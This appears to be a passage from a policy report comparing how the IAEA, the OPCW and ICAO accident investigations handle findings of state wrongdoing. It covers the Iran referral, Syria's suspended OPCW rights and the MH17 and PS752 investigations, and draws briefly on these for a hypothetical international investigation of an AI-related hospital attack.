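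An AI investigation would probably face a worse version of this problem. Suppose one investigator of the hospital attack thinks a human intruder did the damage and the agent was incidental. The evidence might include State A's most valuable model, so the company would want very few people to see it, and an investigator who was denied access could easily end up in Inspector B's position. But a server log, unlike a steel cylinder, can be copied exactly and kept by laboratories in several countries. A dissenter and a critic can then run the same tests on it years later, and no government can destroy the only copy.

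## What follows when a technical body finds a state in breach?

Even after a finding has withstood criticism, governments have to decide what to do about it. The IAEA has the longest record of such decisions. Between 1991 and 2011, its Board of Governors found six states in breach of their safeguards obligations, and in June 2025 it found one of them, Iran, in breach again. Such a decision is formally called a noncompliance finding, and a decision to report the breach to the UN Security Council is called a referral.

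### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute lays down the route in a few lines:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. If the Board finds that noncompliance has occurred, it calls on the state to put it right at once.
4. The Board reports the matter to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

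The Board can do its part at one meeting or over several, as Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009).

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, reviewed every case up to 2015 and found that none had followed the path the drafters of the IAEA Statute imagined. An inspector who notices something odd usually raises it with the plant's operator first. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the safeguards department writes to the government, and the Director General may call in the ambassador or fly to the capital. Many problems are resolved at this stage, which spares the government embarrassment over an honest mistake and the agency embarrassment over a false alarm.

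Somebody has to judge when a problem is too serious to handle quietly. In North Korea's case, inspectors' findings differed from the government's declaration by 60 grams of nuclear material, which was below the agency's 100-gram threshold for a "discrepancy". Safeguards staff argued about whether to report the difference to the Director General. They did report it, partly because North Korea had been evasive, and it turned out to be an early sign of a weapons programme.

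Since 2003 the IAEA secretariat has avoided the word "noncompliance" in its reports and left that judgement to the Board. If a Director General used the word and the Board then disagreed, the inspectors would look wrong even if their facts were right. Findlay thinks this is a good division of labour. But it also makes the choice of softer words important, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency at the time, asked to see drafts early so he could reword them. One colleague insists that he never changed the substance. Olli Heinonen, a former inspector, complained that the resulting delays gave guilty states time to clean up.

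### When inspectors cannot rule out a bomb

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors are very unlikely to catch a state diverting that material, which means using it for a weapon. The diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement around 1970 knew this, so Article 19 lets the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) act without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that there has been none. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces the clause to the drafters' worry that requiring proof would make the system useless.

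Article 19 shifts much of the burden of proof to the state. A state has promised to declare all its nuclear material, so if inspectors find some that it did not declare, they presume it may have been meant for a weapon, and the state has to explain it. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to do so, but if the explanation fails, the Board can act without establishing what the material was for. Carlson argues that a flat refusal to cooperate is enough by itself, because it wrecks the agreement the state signed.

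In practice, the agency asks a government to account for particular things, such as uranium dust in a particular warehouse, rather than to prove a negative. This is fair when the government knows what was in the warehouse, but much less so when records have vanished or the people involved have died. For Libya, the agency reported that the government's account of old events was "not inconsistent" with its findings, and explained that this meant less confidence than "consistent".

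Carlson holds that the Board cannot infer diversion from uncertainty alone and needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not. Findlay finds a lower standard in past cases, where the Board sometimes acted on grounds for suspicion. Nobody can say which standard is correct, because the agency's members have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Board must report a breach it has found. The Statute uses "shall", while Article 19 uses "may". In 2003 the agency's legal counsel concluded that the Board had a choice. Carlson thinks that "may" only confirms the Board's power to act on suspicion, and doesn't allow it to keep an established breach from the Security Council. The Board has acted as though it had a choice. In different cases it has declined to make a finding, made one but delayed the report, reported "for information purposes only", and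 reported straight away.

### Were like cases treated alike?

This table draws mainly on Findlay's comparison of the cases:

| Case | What the state had done | Did the Board find noncompliance? | Did it report to the Security Council? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Run a secret weapons programme | Yes | The Council was already dealing with Iraq |
| Romania, 1992 | Separated a little plutonium under its former regime | Yes | For information only |
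| North Korea, 1993 | Hidden nuclear material and refused access | Yes | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Bought enrichment equipment and weapon designs | Yes | For information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Run undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | No | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Left material and activities undeclared | No | No |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Hidden enrichment work for years | Yes, in September 2005 | Yes, in February 2006 |
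| Syria, 2011 | Failed to declare what was very likely a reactor | Yes | Yes |

Libya had gone much further towards a bomb than South Korea or Egypt, yet the Board praised it even while finding it in breach, so the size of the breach does not explain the pattern. Libya had given up its programme, let inspectors in promptly and handed over its equipment. With Iraq in mind, it had also asked for reassurance that nobody would treat a report to the Council as grounds for military action. It makes sense to treat a confession leniently, because governments would otherwise have little reason to confess.

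Cooperation does not explain how the IAEA's Board treated South Korea, though. In August 2004 the South Korean government told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier, and it soon admitted to plutonium experiments from the early 1980s. It said the scientists had acted without permission. ElBaradei, the agency's director general, called the failures "a matter of serious concern", and the Board's chair repeated the phrase in a summary, but the Board passed no resolution.

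Romania's case is hard to reconcile with South Korea's. Romania's new government volunteered that the old one had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium, and the IAEA Board still found noncompliance and informed the Security Council. South Korea also came forward, and its quantities were also tiny, but its record was worse because it had denied the plutonium work in 1999 and refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003.

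Carlson attributes South Korea's failures, and Egypt's, to poor training and weak regulators. Australia argued at the time that the experiments had been small and brief. These points are fair, but they would also have applied to much of Romania's case. Goldschmidt called the decision an "unfortunate precedent" that was at least partly political, and the diplomacy of 2004 supports him. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and American officials did not want an ally grouped with Iran. The American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting, while the United States was arguing that Iran's referral should be automatic.

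The IAEA Board treated similar cases in roughly the same way, though it favoured at least one friendly state. Findlay proposes that the Board report every breach to the Security Council, if only for information. This would have caused South Korea some embarrassment, but it would also have prevented Iran from using unequal treatment as an argument.

### Iran: the second finding

In the second Iranian case, the agency pressed Iran from 2019 onward to explain traces of processed uranium at places it had never declared. In May 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi reported that three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and inspectors did not know where it had gone. They had also found signs that Iran had cleaned up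 sites before they could examine them.

By then the Board had passed five resolutions in five years asking Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 it went further, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It made three findings:

- Iran's failure to cooperate fully since 2019 was noncompliance under Article XII.C.
- The agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.
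- Grossi's inability to give an assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

None of these is a finding that Iran was building a bomb. The Board also put off the referral, saying it would decide the "timing and content" of the report later. Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reported that Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant.

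Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran's parliament then passed a bill to suspend cooperation with the agency. Inspectors eventually got back into undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the bombed ones. The United States and Israel began a second air campaign in February 2026. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, reports that by September inspectors had not entered any declared nuclear facility since June.

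The loss of access matters because the agency estimated that, before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. That is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check.

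The Board returned to Iran several times before it made the referral:

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found noncompliance and put off the referral | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full cooperation and information on the enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding and warned of further action | 21 | 3 | 10 |
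| 9 September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against both the finding and the referral, joined by Burkina Faso in 2025 and Niger in 2026. The majority grew, but the Board's membership changes every year, so the totals don't show that any state changed its position.

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors of the referral called it a "mandatory obligation" that the Board had repeatedly deferred to give Iran time. This argument is slightly odd, since a duty that a body can postpone for 15 months is at least partly a choice. Their claim that patience had not worked was more convincing. The IAEA Board had asked for complete information and access in its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and Iran provided neither over the next three months.

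Under the IAEA board's referral of Iran, the UN Security Council receives Director General Rafael Grossi's latest report and the board's resolutions. The referral itself imposes no sanctions, and Russia or China can veto any proposed in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

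### Iran's charge of politicisation

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the referral a "political tool". Its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had not been in noncompliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). But the Board made its finding the day before the attacks began, and the finding concerned questions that Iran had failed to answer for six years.

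The argument is stronger on access. Najafi said the strikes had made safe inspections "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran and the United States were again exchanging fire in the week of the vote. Iran's diplomats also pointed out that the agency itself had withdrawn inspectors because of the danger, Rudaw reported. The agency replies that no technical or nuclear-safety reason now keeps inspectors out and that it could resume work at short notice. Grossi has also insisted that Iran cannot suspend its obligations on its own.

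Carlson notes that under the standard safeguards agreement, if a state has to limit access for a time, it and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. Two months later, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, which makes it hard to accept that the war was the only obstacle. Iran could also have told the agency how much uranium it still had without letting anyone into a bombed tunnel, though it may fear, with some reason, that its enemies would use the details to choose targets.

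Iran's strongest complaint concerns who was accusing it. The United States bombed facilities that were under safeguards, then co-sponsored a resolution about the resulting lack of inspections. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi objected to using the disruption "as a pretext". Iran's First Vice President, Mohammad Reza Aref, spoke of double standards. Israel never joined the NPT, so the Board cannot find it in breach of the obligations that Iran accepted. The difference in treatment is legally consistent, but Iranians understandably resent it.

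The Board is political by design because its members are governments, so its votes deserve close scrutiny. But that casts little doubt on the evidence from the uranium particles. To rebut the finding, Iran would have to explain how the particles got where inspectors found them.

### What the finding caused

The June 2025 finding may not have caused all the events that quickly followed it. Iran announced a new enrichment site within hours. The announcement was probably a response to the finding, since Iran's government said so, but the government had almost certainly begun planning the site earlier.

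The finding probably did not cause the Israeli attack, which would very likely have gone ahead even if the Board had voted the other way. The day before the vote, the United States was already pulling staff out of the region, and President Trump had warned of air strikes if talks with Iran failed. An air campaign against several well-defended sites also takes more than a day to prepare. Israel may still have welcomed the finding, or even waited for it, because it made the attack easier to justify.

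Iran stopped cooperating after the strikes, so they explain the loss of access better than the finding does. Iran had also accused Grossi of bias over the report behind the finding, and that accusation may have made the suspension easier to pass. The bombing directly disrupted at least one inspection. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

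After the November resolution, Iran's Foreign Minister, Abbas Araghchi, declared the Cairo agreement terminated and blamed the resolution. But Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that Iran had already announced that the deal was void. The resolution gave Iran an occasion to make this formal, and perhaps removed a small chance of reviving the deal.

UN sanctions on Iran did return in September 2025, but by another route. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to a "snapback", under which any party to the deal could complain of a serious failure to perform and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually allows a member to block sanctions, could be used to restore them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August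 2025. They did not need a noncompliance finding to do so, though the finding may have helped them to justify it. They also had a separate reason to act, because their right to use the snapback was about to expire. Iran, Russia and China reject the result as unlawful.

The September 2026 referral is the only major step that clearly depended on the finding, because without a breach the Board would have had nothing to refer under Article XII.C.

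### A penalty without a veto

The OPCW can punish a member without involving the United Nations. In July 2020, after the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) had blamed Syria's air force for the attacks at Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria met none of these demands.

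In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council, and hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). No member had received this penalty before. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021), well above the required two-thirds majority. Russia and China voted against the suspension but could not block it.

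The suspension of Syria's voting rights was a mild penalty. Syria remained a member, could still attend meetings, and was still bound by all its obligations under the Convention. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the suspension as largely symbolic. Assad's government did not meet the demands in its remaining three and a half years in power, and it is hard to imagine a government that had used sarin changing course to recover one vote among 193.

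Syria regained its vote without completing the three measures required by the 2021 decision. Under that decision, its rights would return only once the Director-General reported that all three were complete. Fadel Abdulghany, of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open in late June 2026 (Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). With the measures incomplete, the Conference changed the test in November 2025. It let the Executive Council decide whether to restore the rights, "taking into account any progress made", and said that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the Council restored the rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors.

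This was probably the right decision. The new authorities had cooperated with inspectors and, in June 2026, amended the declaration to add weapons and facilities that Assad had hidden. It would have been unreasonable to keep punishing them for his refusal, especially as some of the remaining questions may no longer be answerable. The Council also adopted arrangements the same day for inspecting storage sites and verifying destruction, so the members were not relying on promises alone when they restored Syria's vote. Still, the next state to lose its rights will remember that the members relaxed a written condition, whatever they wrote about precedent.

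### When enforcement is blocked

Governments can still act on a finding individually when the Security Council is blocked. They can refuse to sell the state sensitive equipment, freeze assets within their borders, or require any later deal to address the finding. The sponsors of the Iranian referral have already said that no agreement will last unless it deals with the noncompliance.

A finding can also become useful after the government that ignored it has fallen. The OPCW secretariat refused for years to accept Syria's declaration, which achieved little under Assad but left his successors a list of questions to answer. Libya resolved its case more quickly. In September 2008, after more than four years of checks, the IAEA Board agreed that the issues were "no longer outstanding". But all of this may have little effect on a determined government, as when North Korea left the NPT and built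 nuclear weapons.

Sometimes a finding makes the inspectors' work harder, because a government that resents it can cut their access. The Board kept delaying Iran's referral with this in mind, but the delay gained no access, and an earlier referral might not have gained any either. Inspectors who keep quiet to protect their access also risk certifying a programme they can only partly see.

The penalties that got past Russia and China were ones that states had agreed on years earlier. The power to suspend a member's rights was in the Chemical Weapons Convention before anyone knew that Syria would join, and Russia and China accepted the snapback in 2015 as part of a bargain they wanted. In the hospital case, State C's friends would be unlikely to agree to a new penalty once investigators had named State C. They might have accepted a general rule beforehand, for example that a state which refuses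 to hand over an AI company's records loses its vote until it does. Such a rule would borrow the most useful feature of Article 19, because investigators would have to show only that the state had refused, not what the records contained.

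## Can states investigate a disaster together without assigning blame?

After most air crashes, the governments involved want to know the cause, because aircraft of the same type are still carrying their citizens. The no-blame rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention depend on that common interest. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation. The OPCW and the IAEA, by contrast, often have to investigate governments that would rather keep them out.

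The definition of "cause" follows the same rule. It covers any action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and identifying a cause does not imply fault. An investigator can write that a captain descended too early without deciding whether the captain was careless.

Annex 13 also covers some disasters that people wouldn't normally call accidents. Its definition excludes injuries inflicted by other people, such as a stabbing on board, but includes serious structural damage to the aircraft, whatever the cause. A missile strike that destroys an airliner therefore counts as an "accident", and the no-blame procedure applies.

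### Who leads and who takes part

The state where the aircraft came down, called the State of Occurrence, must open an investigation and run it, but it can pass some or all of the work to another state or a regional investigation organisation if they agree. When a crash happens outside any state's territory, the state where the aircraft is registered takes charge. ICAO officials join only if the investigating state asks them.

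Up to four other states have a right to take part: those where the aircraft is registered, where the airline is based, where the aircraft's designer is based and where the manufacturer assembled it. One state often fills several of these roles. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crash happened in Ethiopia, where the aircraft was registered and the airline was based, and the aircraft had been designed and assembled in the United States.

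Each of these states can appoint an accredited representative, usually from its own accident agency. The representative can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. They may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the read-out of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must hand over all relevant information they have, and they may not reveal the investigation's findings without the leading state's consent.

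A state whose citizens died, but that has no other link to the flight, has a much smaller role. It can send an expert to visit the scene, receive the facts that investigators have approved for release, and follow the investigation's progress. Any state that supplies information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request can take a fuller role, though the leading state may limit the helping state's role to the matters on which it helped.

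These rights let Boeing's engineers take part in an investigation of a Boeing aircraft. This is a conflict of interest, but investigators could hardly do without them, since few other people know the aircraft so well. Annex 13 limits the risk by giving control to a single investigator-in-charge and by requiring every state to make its accident agency independent of its aviation authorities.

States may depart from most of Annex 13 if they notify ICAO. But three duties come from Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, so states cannot opt out of them by notifying ICAO. When a foreign aircraft crashes on a state's territory and people die or suffer serious injuries, the state must hold an inquiry, admit observers from the state of registry, and send that state the findings.

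### From the first call to the final report

For a large airliner, the investigation runs roughly as follows. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from IATA, the airlines' trade association, has a flow chart of much the same sequence.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The State of Occurrence alerts the four other states and ICAO | "With a minimum of delay" |
| Reply | Those states send what they know about the aircraft and crew, and say whether they will take part | As soon as possible |
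| Preliminary report | Investigators send the early facts to the states concerned and ICAO | 30 days after the accident |
| Comments | The participating states respond to the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 on request |
| Final report | The investigating state publishes it | 12 months, if possible |
| Interim statement | If the report is late, the state publishes an account of progress and safety issues | Every anniversary of the accident |
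| Reply to recommendations | States that receive safety recommendations explain what they will do | 90 days |

The preliminary report contains established facts and no verdict. The current edition recommends publishing it when an accident attracts a lot of public attention. Investigators can also recommend urgent safety measures at any stage of the investigation. A state may reject a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons.

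The rule on comments covers how to handle disagreement over a report, a problem that damaged the OPCW's work on Douma. If a participating state disagrees with part of the draft, the investigating state must either amend the report to reflect the comment or, if the other state wishes, attach it. Had a similar rule applied to inspectors, the Fact-Finding Mission would have had to reflect Ian Henderson's paper on the cylinders in its report or attach it. But Annex 13 gives this right only to states, so an investigator who disagrees with colleagues has to persuade a government to take up the point.

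The rule can also fail. Ethiopia published its final report on the 737 MAX crash in December 2022, almost four years after the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the aircraft's flight-control software had repeatedly pushed its nose down, but thought Ethiopia had paid too little attention to how the crew responded. Both countries had a stake in the findings, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing, which made the aircraft, is American. The board complained that the report only linked to an outdated version of its comments, and published the current version itself, so readers could at least compare the two accounts.

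### Why investigators protect what pilots say

Annex 13 requires the safety investigation to stay separate from legal proceedings, but it does not stop anyone from suing an airline or prosecuting a pilot. States can separate the safety and judicial investigations by using different experts for each. If both teams need the same evidence, such as a flight recorder, a court official can carry it to the laboratory, which preserves the court's chain of custody while the safety investigators read the data.

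The separation matters most for records of what people said. Investigators normally may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information, air traffic control recordings or their own opinions for purposes other than the investigation. They may quote these records in the final report only where necessary for the analysis, and they may not publish the names of the people involved. States must also keep cockpit audio from the public, even after the investigation ends.

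A court can sometimes obtain a protected record, but a national authority must first find that the court cannot determine an important disputed fact without it. The authority must then decide whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to this and future investigations. It considers whether the record suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent, so an honest mistake should receive more protection than a crime.

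Suppose a mechanic fits a valve backwards because its two ends look almost identical. If her statement might go straight to a prosecutor, her lawyer will probably tell her to say nothing. Investigators may then take months to discover the confusing design, and other mechanics may make the same mistake in the meantime. If she can speak safely, the manufacturer can change the valve within weeks. The prosecutor can still examine the wreckage and question her separately, with the usual legal protections.

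This is a good argument, but it depends on witnesses trusting the promise. National laws differ, and Annex 13 only recommends that states consider keeping the final report out of blame proceedings, for example by barring its use as evidence. The report is public, so an injured passenger's lawyer can read it and look for independent evidence of the same facts. Airline executives therefore have reason to be careful about what they tell investigators, even if mechanics can speak more freely.

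The protection also does little to reassure a government whose soldiers destroyed an airliner. Such a government fears the finding itself, because once the public knows that a missile hit the aircraft, people will ask whose missile it was.

### When investigations stop early

CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* cites an IATA figure that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had a published final report. Many of the missing reports are probably due to slow work, small agencies and recent accidents still under investigation. But the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that cases in conflict zones, or with suspected hostile acts, account for a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report.

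On 27 March 2026 the 36-state ICAO Council amended Annex 13 because, ICAO said, states had ended some investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so that final reports came late or not at all. The concern arose from recent accidents linked to suspected "unlawful interference", the aviation term for attacks, hijackings and similar acts. Annex 13 already required investigators to alert the security authorities if they suspected such an act, but it did not require them to stop their own work.

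The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) describes the draft amendment. A new note makes clear that a state must finish the safety investigation even if someone attacked the aircraft. The draft also removes the word "available" from the rule that investigators must have access to "all available evidential material", because officials could use it as an excuse to hold back sensitive data. ICAO confirms that its Council approved a change to guarantee unrestricted access.

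The third part concerns conflicts of interest. A state under suspicion may delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, invite ICAO or other states to observe it, and publish verified facts promptly. The draft put this advice in an attachment to Annex 13. Attachments are guidance, not binding standards, so a government that ordered an attack can ignore it. The advice is more likely to help a government that is innocent, or has made a mistake, and wants others to believe its report. It also gives the victims' governments an agreed text to cite when they ask why a suspect has kept control of the investigation.

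None of this applies until 23 November 2028, to give states time to change their laws and procedures.

### Iran investigates its own missiles

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 left Tehran early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. An air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Because the crash happened in Iran, Annex 13 made Iran responsible for the investigation, even though its own forces had caused the crash.

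Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, until the government admitted it on 11 January. By then, workers had cleared much of the crash site. Iran kept the flight recorders until July, when French specialists read them in Paris with representatives of several countries present.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, part of the country's civil aviation authority, published its final report in March 2021. It found that the missile unit's crew had not realigned their system correctly after moving it, so the operator misjudged the airliner's direction by about 107 degrees. He took the plane for a threat, tried and failed to reach his commanders, and fired without permission.

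Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens and permanent residents, objected that the report gave little evidence about why the unit had fired. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it blamed the operator and also blamed senior officials for putting air defences on alert without closing the airspace. Iran's report may therefore have been roughly right about the immediate mistake and weakest on the people who made it possible. The no-blame rule does not excuse this weakness, because Annex 13's format for a final report calls for the "deeper systemic causes" as well as the immediate ones.

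Annex 13 gave the other states little remedy. It recommends that they ask to take over the investigation if the State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, and that they proceed with the information they have if it does not answer within 30 days. This did not apply because Iran had investigated. Even states that do take over gain no automatic right to enter the crash site or examine the wreckage.

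Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom instead brought a case in January 2024 under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which lets the ICAO Council decide disputes between states. They alleged that Iran had unlawfully used weapons against a civil aircraft. Iran (2025) says the Council gave it twelve weeks to reply, then three more, and that it responded three days before the new deadline. Iran objected to the Council's jurisdiction, and the Council ruled on the objection on 17 March 2025. A month later, according to ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025), Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. The two sides were still disputing whether the Council could hear the case more than five years after the crash.

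### MH17: the safety investigation

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The plane was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, and 196 of the dead were Dutch. The wreckage fell on land held by Russian-backed separatists. Ukraine was the State of Occurrence, but it could not reach the site, and it was also a possible suspect because its army had missiles of the same general type. Within a week, Ukraine had handed the safety investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent agency.

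The UN Security Council, including Russia, unanimously supported an independent international investigation in line with aviation rules. Malaysia, Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Russia had representatives in the Dutch investigation. The separatists gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and a British laboratory read them.

Investigators compared when a burst of sound in the last 20 milliseconds of the cockpit recording reached each of the cockpit microphones, and could tell that the explosion had come from outside, above and to the left. The damage to the aircraft and the metal fragments in it were consistent with this. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead belonged to a Buk, a Russian-made air defence system, and that the missile was launched from an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine, but it did not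 say who launched it.

The Board also found that Ukraine had good reason to close the airspace before the attack. On the day of the crash, 160 airliners flew over the area before Ukraine closed it. A no-blame investigation should produce findings like this, which can save lives even if no one identifies the people who fired. The finding is also evidence against the charge that the Dutch simply protected Ukraine.

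The investigation took longer than Annex 13 provides for. The preliminary report took 54 days and the final report almost 15 months, partly because fighting kept the Dutch Safety Board's investigators away from the wreckage until November 2014. Russia's cooperation was limited. It told the Board that it had not kept its raw radar data, then presented some in September 2016, a day or two before criminal investigators were due to report. Almaz-Antey, the Russian company that makes the Buk, gave technical advice but disputed the type of missile and the launch area. At the time, the company was trying to escape European sanctions imposed after the attack.

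### MH17: the search for the people responsible

Prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a separate criminal investigation. In 2016 they identified the launch site as a field near the separatist-held village of Pervomaiskyi, and in 2018 they traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. They used intercepted phone calls, photographs of the launcher on the road, witness statements and soil samples, and they appealed publicly for more witnesses.

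Ukraine's place on the criminal investigation team was a weakness, because its security service supplied many of the intercepted calls and Ukraine stood to benefit if the team blamed Russia. But investigators could compare the calls with phone mast data and with photographs taken by members of the public. The case would have been much weaker without that independent evidence.

The five countries wanted an international court to try the suspects, and in July 2015 Malaysia asked the Security Council to create one. Eleven of the council's 15 members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The countries then agreed that the Netherlands would hold the trial under Dutch law, which did not require Russia's consent.

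In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder, and acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov. The three convicted men had helped to obtain and deploy the missile launcher, and had no lawful right to take part in the fighting. The judges thought the missile's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse the three. The court sentenced them to life in their absence, and Russia has refused to extradite the two Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

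In February 2023 the prosecutors in the criminal investigation reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but said they did not have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. Putin also has immunity in Dutch courts while he is head of state, as Радіо Свобода's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії* points out.

### MH17: the case against Russia

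A criminal conviction does not decide whether a state broke international law. The Netherlands and Australia had held Russia responsible since 2018, and in March 2022 they brought a case before the ICAO Council. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia argued that the Council had no jurisdiction and lost in 2023. The Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* called this result an important step. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024, but the Council continued without it.

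On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". According to ICAO (2025), this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. It issued a written decision on 30 June. In July the European Court of Human Rights, in a separate case, also held Russia responsible for destroying MH17. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has since published a study of that judgment for practitioners, which covers the court's approach to evidence.

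Russia appealed against the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It relies mainly on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers.

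The Council had considered Article 89. It held, in a passage quoted in Pezzano (2026), *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the law of armed conflict. The Council could therefore still condemn an unlawful attack on an airliner. Pezzano goes further and argues that a state that starts a war of aggression should never benefit from Article 89, but concedes that this would be hard to apply here because there is no authoritative finding that Russia was the aggressor in that part of Ukraine in 2014. Russia has also always denied firing the missile, which makes it awkward for it to claim freedom of action under Article 89.

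Russia's complaint about bias deserves more attention. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports that Russia calls the Netherlands an "interested party" and accuses Ukraine of fabricating evidence. The Netherlands was certainly an interested party, as it led the safety investigation, helped run the criminal one, tried the suspects and then brought a case against Russia. Its safety investigators and judges were independent of the government, but a sceptic might reasonably have preferred more of this work to be done elsewhere. Russia helped prevent that by vetoing the proposed tribunal.

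The later cases also made it harder to separate safety investigations from blame. Ukrainian News' *Russia appeals to International Court of Justice ICAO decision on flight MH17* reports Russia's objection that the Council considered both the technical and the criminal investigation. Annex 13 discourages national courts from using the analysis in a safety report to determine liability, but the report's facts are public, and it would be strange to make judges ignore them. A government that expects to be accused will know this and may treat the no-blame investigation as the first stage of a case against it.

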